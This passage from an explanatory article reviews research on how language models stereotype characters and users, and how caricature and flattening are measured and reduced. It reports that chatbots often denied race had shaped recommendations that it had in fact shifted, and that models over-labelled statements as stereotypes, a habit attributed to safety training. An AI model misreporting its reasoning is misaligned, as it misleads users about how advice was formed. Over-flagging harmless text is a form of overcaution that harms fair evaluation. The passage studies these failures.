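The three previous problems affect characters, but a model can also stereotype the person it is talking to. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven chatbots about 120,000 invented requests for recommendations of American universities or of neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some users stated their race, while others only hinted at it through dialect or a detail such as volunteering for an organisation that serves Black communities. The researchers then used official statistics to calculate what share of the residents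 or students in each recommended place were of the user's race.

Stating a race changed the recommendations substantially, which may be what a user who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" wants. But details associated with a race also changed them, without users asking for that. Dialect had little effect on the recommendations. The descriptions of neighbourhoods also differed, even among users who differed only in dialect, with Hispanic users getting "chef-friendly" neighbourhoods and Asian users "foodie-friendly" ones.

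The chatbots often denied that race had played a part. In the neighbourhoods that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended to Black users, the average share of Black residents was 12.5% when the request gave no sign of race. When the request did indicate race, the share was 17.1% if the model later denied having considered it and 36.5% if the model acknowledged it. A user can't rely on a chatbot's later answer, because it is new text and not a record of how the chatbot chose.

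Removing every sign of race did not make the advice neutral. White users got similar recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, while other users had to reveal theirs to get advice that took it into account. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examines how stereotypes shape answers when users only hint at who they are. The seven chatbots tested are now old, and current ones may behave differently. Developers who generate conversations between users and assistants should still check for this pattern, because a model trained on those conversations could learn to give a user named Camila different advice from one named Emily.

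### Which harms have researchers documented?

In 2023, Meta introduced an AI profile called Liv, a "proud Black queer momma of two" who talked about Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and her mother's fried chicken. When Meta's AI profiles drew wide attention in 2025, critics called Liv a caricature, and Meta shut the profiles down.

According to Wang and colleagues, earlier research found that AI writing suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. In another study they cite, speakers of African American English preferred a chatbot that used Standard American English, and some called the version in their own variety "a mockery". A chatbot can therefore offend people by adapting to them as well as by failing to adapt.

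Other harms are plausible but undocumented in this research. Bhatt and colleagues warn that repeated stories could erase cultural differences, but they measured the stories, not their effect on readers. Kantharuban and colleagues fear that biased advice could reinforce segregation, but their users were invented, so the study did not observe anyone choosing a home or university based on the advice. Researchers would have to follow real readers or users over time to establish either harm.

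### How to measure a caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, define a caricature as an answer that sets a persona apart and exaggerates its differences. Their method needs three sets of answers. For a Chilean character discussing laptops, these would be answers from a Chilean about laptops, from "a person" about laptops, and from a Chilean with no topic given.

The first step is to train a program to distinguish the Chilean's answers about laptops from the person's. If it can't, there is no caricature. If it can, the researchers find the words that separate the Chilean with no topic from the person discussing laptops. They use these words to build a scale of meaning that runs from the topic to the persona, and place each set of answers on it:

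exaggeration = [*s*(Chilean, laptops) − *s*(person, laptops)] / [*s*(Chilean, no topic) − *s*(person, laptops)]

Here *s* is a set's average position on the scale. Suppose the person scores −0.20, the Chilean with no topic 0.30, and the Chilean discussing laptops 0.10 (these figures are invented). The exaggeration is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, so the laptop conversation scores more than halfway from the person to generic talk about being Chilean. When GPT-4 played a nonbinary person discussing computers, for example, it wrote mostly about identity. Its answers were most prone to caricature for political and marginalised groups and for general, uncontroversial topics.

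This method is cheap because it requires no data from real people, but it can't show whether a difference is true. It also works badly when the topic, such as Chilean food, is part of the stereotype, because the two ends of the scale are hard to separate.

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, compare models with real survey answers instead. For each question, they average the countries' answers and measure how far each country is from that average:

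preservation = average distance in the model's answers / average distance in people's answers

A score of 100% means that the differences between countries in the model's output are as large as the real ones. A lower score indicates flattening, and a higher score indicates caricature. When the prompt specified only a country, four open models scored between 184% and 501%.

These percentages make the exaggeration look larger than it is, because the distance measure grows roughly with the square of the gap. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another agree with a statement. If a model gives 70% and 30%, it has doubled the gap, but its score is about 415%. The models' scores therefore correspond to gaps roughly 1.4 to 2.2 times the real ones. That is still a clear exaggeration, and the prompt included only where the respondent was born and lived.

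A score near 100% can also hide mistakes. Two countries could swap their answers without changing the score, so a developer needs to check the direction of each difference.

### Can a model filter out stereotypes?

A developer might ask a model to read each finished conversation and reject the stereotyped ones. *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering et al., 2026) tested a simpler version of this task, in which models decided whether people in a given country would recognise a short statement as a stereotype. Each of the 728 statements is a stereotype somewhere, but people in other countries may not recognise it. The claim that Mexicans are lazy, for example, is a recognised stereotype in the United States but not in the Netherlands or China.

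The models labelled statements as stereotypes far too often. Of the statements that are not recognised stereotypes in the United States, GPT-5.2 correctly classified only 13% when prompted in English, and the three smaller models correctly classified between 13% and 21%. Across the three countries and three prompt languages, GPT-5.2 performed worst of the four models in seven of the nine combinations, though the researchers had switched off its built-in reasoning.

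Dutch prompts often worked better than English ones, even for American stereotypes, so local knowledge alone doesn't explain the effect of prompt language. Spliethöver and colleagues suspect that safety training, which is probably strongest in English, makes models treat any harmful-sounding sentence as a stereotype. Further training on general instructions in the local language usually helped.

The test shows that these models can't reliably judge what counts as a stereotype in a particular country. The researchers warn that using such detectors as benchmarks could make a biased system look fair. The test doesn't measure how often the models would flag harmless text, because every statement in it is a stereotype somewhere.

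Even a perfect detector of stereotyped sentences would miss much of the stereotyping in generated dialogue. A single conversation in which Camila arrives late contains no stereotyped statement. The pattern appears only in a count across the whole set, as with the 499 texts that mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

### Should a prompt name a culture at all?

Zhou and colleagues argue that much cultural data encourages essentialism, the belief that membership of a group fixes what a person is like. Some projects search the web for statements like "in this group, people believe that", but such text mostly records what people say about a group. Midwestern Americans may call a fizzy drink "pop", but once this is well known, people repeat it whether or not they have heard a Midwesterner speak. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these projects can only learn stereotypes. Some researchers collect such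 statements as cultural knowledge, while others collect them so that models can avoid them.

This argument is persuasive for text about cultures, but weaker for evidence that doesn't depend on what outsiders say, such as surveys in which people rate what is appropriate in their own society or recordings of how they treat a guest.

Labels can also backfire, as they did for minority raters in the study by Occhipinti and colleagues.

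One argument for labels is that a model that treats everyone identically still has a default. Writers who tested *Fabula* found that characters came out white and middle class when the writers didn't specify a background. Labels also make it possible to count, and nobody could have noticed that northeastern Indian dishes were missing without a record of which state each dish came from.

Users' own preferences don't establish where localisation becomes stereotype. Wang and colleagues interviewed 12 users of AI companions, who disagreed about which portrayals were meaningful and which were stereotypes. Some rejected explicit signals of race but still expected culturally distinctive answers.

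Much of the dispute eases if developers separate the label in their records from the label in the prompt. They need the label in their records to find out who is missing. They can often replace the label in the prompt with facts about the scene, such as the city, the speakers' relationship and the norm that applies. A surname is a possible compromise, though *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* warns that models sometimes misread surnames.

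### Testing the remedies

More varied personas can replace caricature with flattening, where countries look too similar. Chae and colleagues also gave their models detailed profiles covering personality, beliefs and lifestyle. The scores fell to between 14% and 59%, so the models' countries differed less than the real ones. The researchers had drawn the details from the same fixed list for every country, which made some flattening almost inevitable. When shorter personas were expanded into profiles, the scores were between 44% and 99%. The obvious improvement, which this experiment did not test, is to draw each detail as often as it occurs in the country.

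The generated personas in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) also over-represent North America and Europe, and people aged 30 to 49. Won and Hu cite earlier work in which combining answers from several languages increased the range of perspectives, though variety alone doesn't make the answers accurate.

Regional lists address the Mapuche problem, but they can create narrower stereotypes, such as every Punjabi character eating the same three dishes. Naming a region isn't enough either, because most of the Indian stories in TALES contained errors even though they were about particular regions. More facts don't guarantee a better portrayal, and Google search made Gemini's answers more stereotyped. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025), a study of disability rather than culture, caregivers found that retrieved information made the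 persona's statements accurate but its tone was still stereotyped.

Community curation is good at finding errors that outsiders miss, such as the khakhra breakfast, but the results depend on who takes part. The 24 people whose comments shaped the categories in TALES came from one academic institution and were about 24 years old on average, so their view of a wedding may differ from their grandparents'. The later study had about one and a half annotators per region, which is enough to find mistakes but not to establish what people in a region agree on. TALES did not test whether correcting the errors improves new stories.

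Asking the user fits best when a chatbot gives advice. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that users should know when a system has inferred their identity and be able to control how it uses that information, but they did not test such a control. The nearest evidence comes from *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which seven models predicted 1,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey. The models received either no information about the person, a demographic profile, or an invented conversation in which the person asked for career or investment advice.

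When GPT-5.1 was given a person's profile, its answers were closer to the middle of that person's demographic group than the person's own answers were in 80.8% of cases. For another member of the group, the figure would be about 50%. Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but a forecaster who always guessed near the middle would score close to 100% on this measure. Such a guess is sensible with so little information, as it was for the norms of 90 societies, and becomes a stereotype when a system treats it as the person's actual opinion.

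With a conversation instead of a profile, the figure for GPT-5.1 fell to 32.4%, meaning its answers were less typical of the group. But they were no more accurate for the individual. Their correlation with people's real answers was 0.61 with a profile, 0.58 with no information, and 0.54 or 0.57 with a conversation, depending on the topic. People may reveal little about their values when they talk about careers, so asking them directly could work better.

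Camila is a fictional character, so a developer can't ask her whether she usually comes late. The developer could instead ask a varied group of people in Santiago how often they come late, then fill a slot for arrival time in those proportions. Some of the Chilean guests would then arrive on time, at seven.
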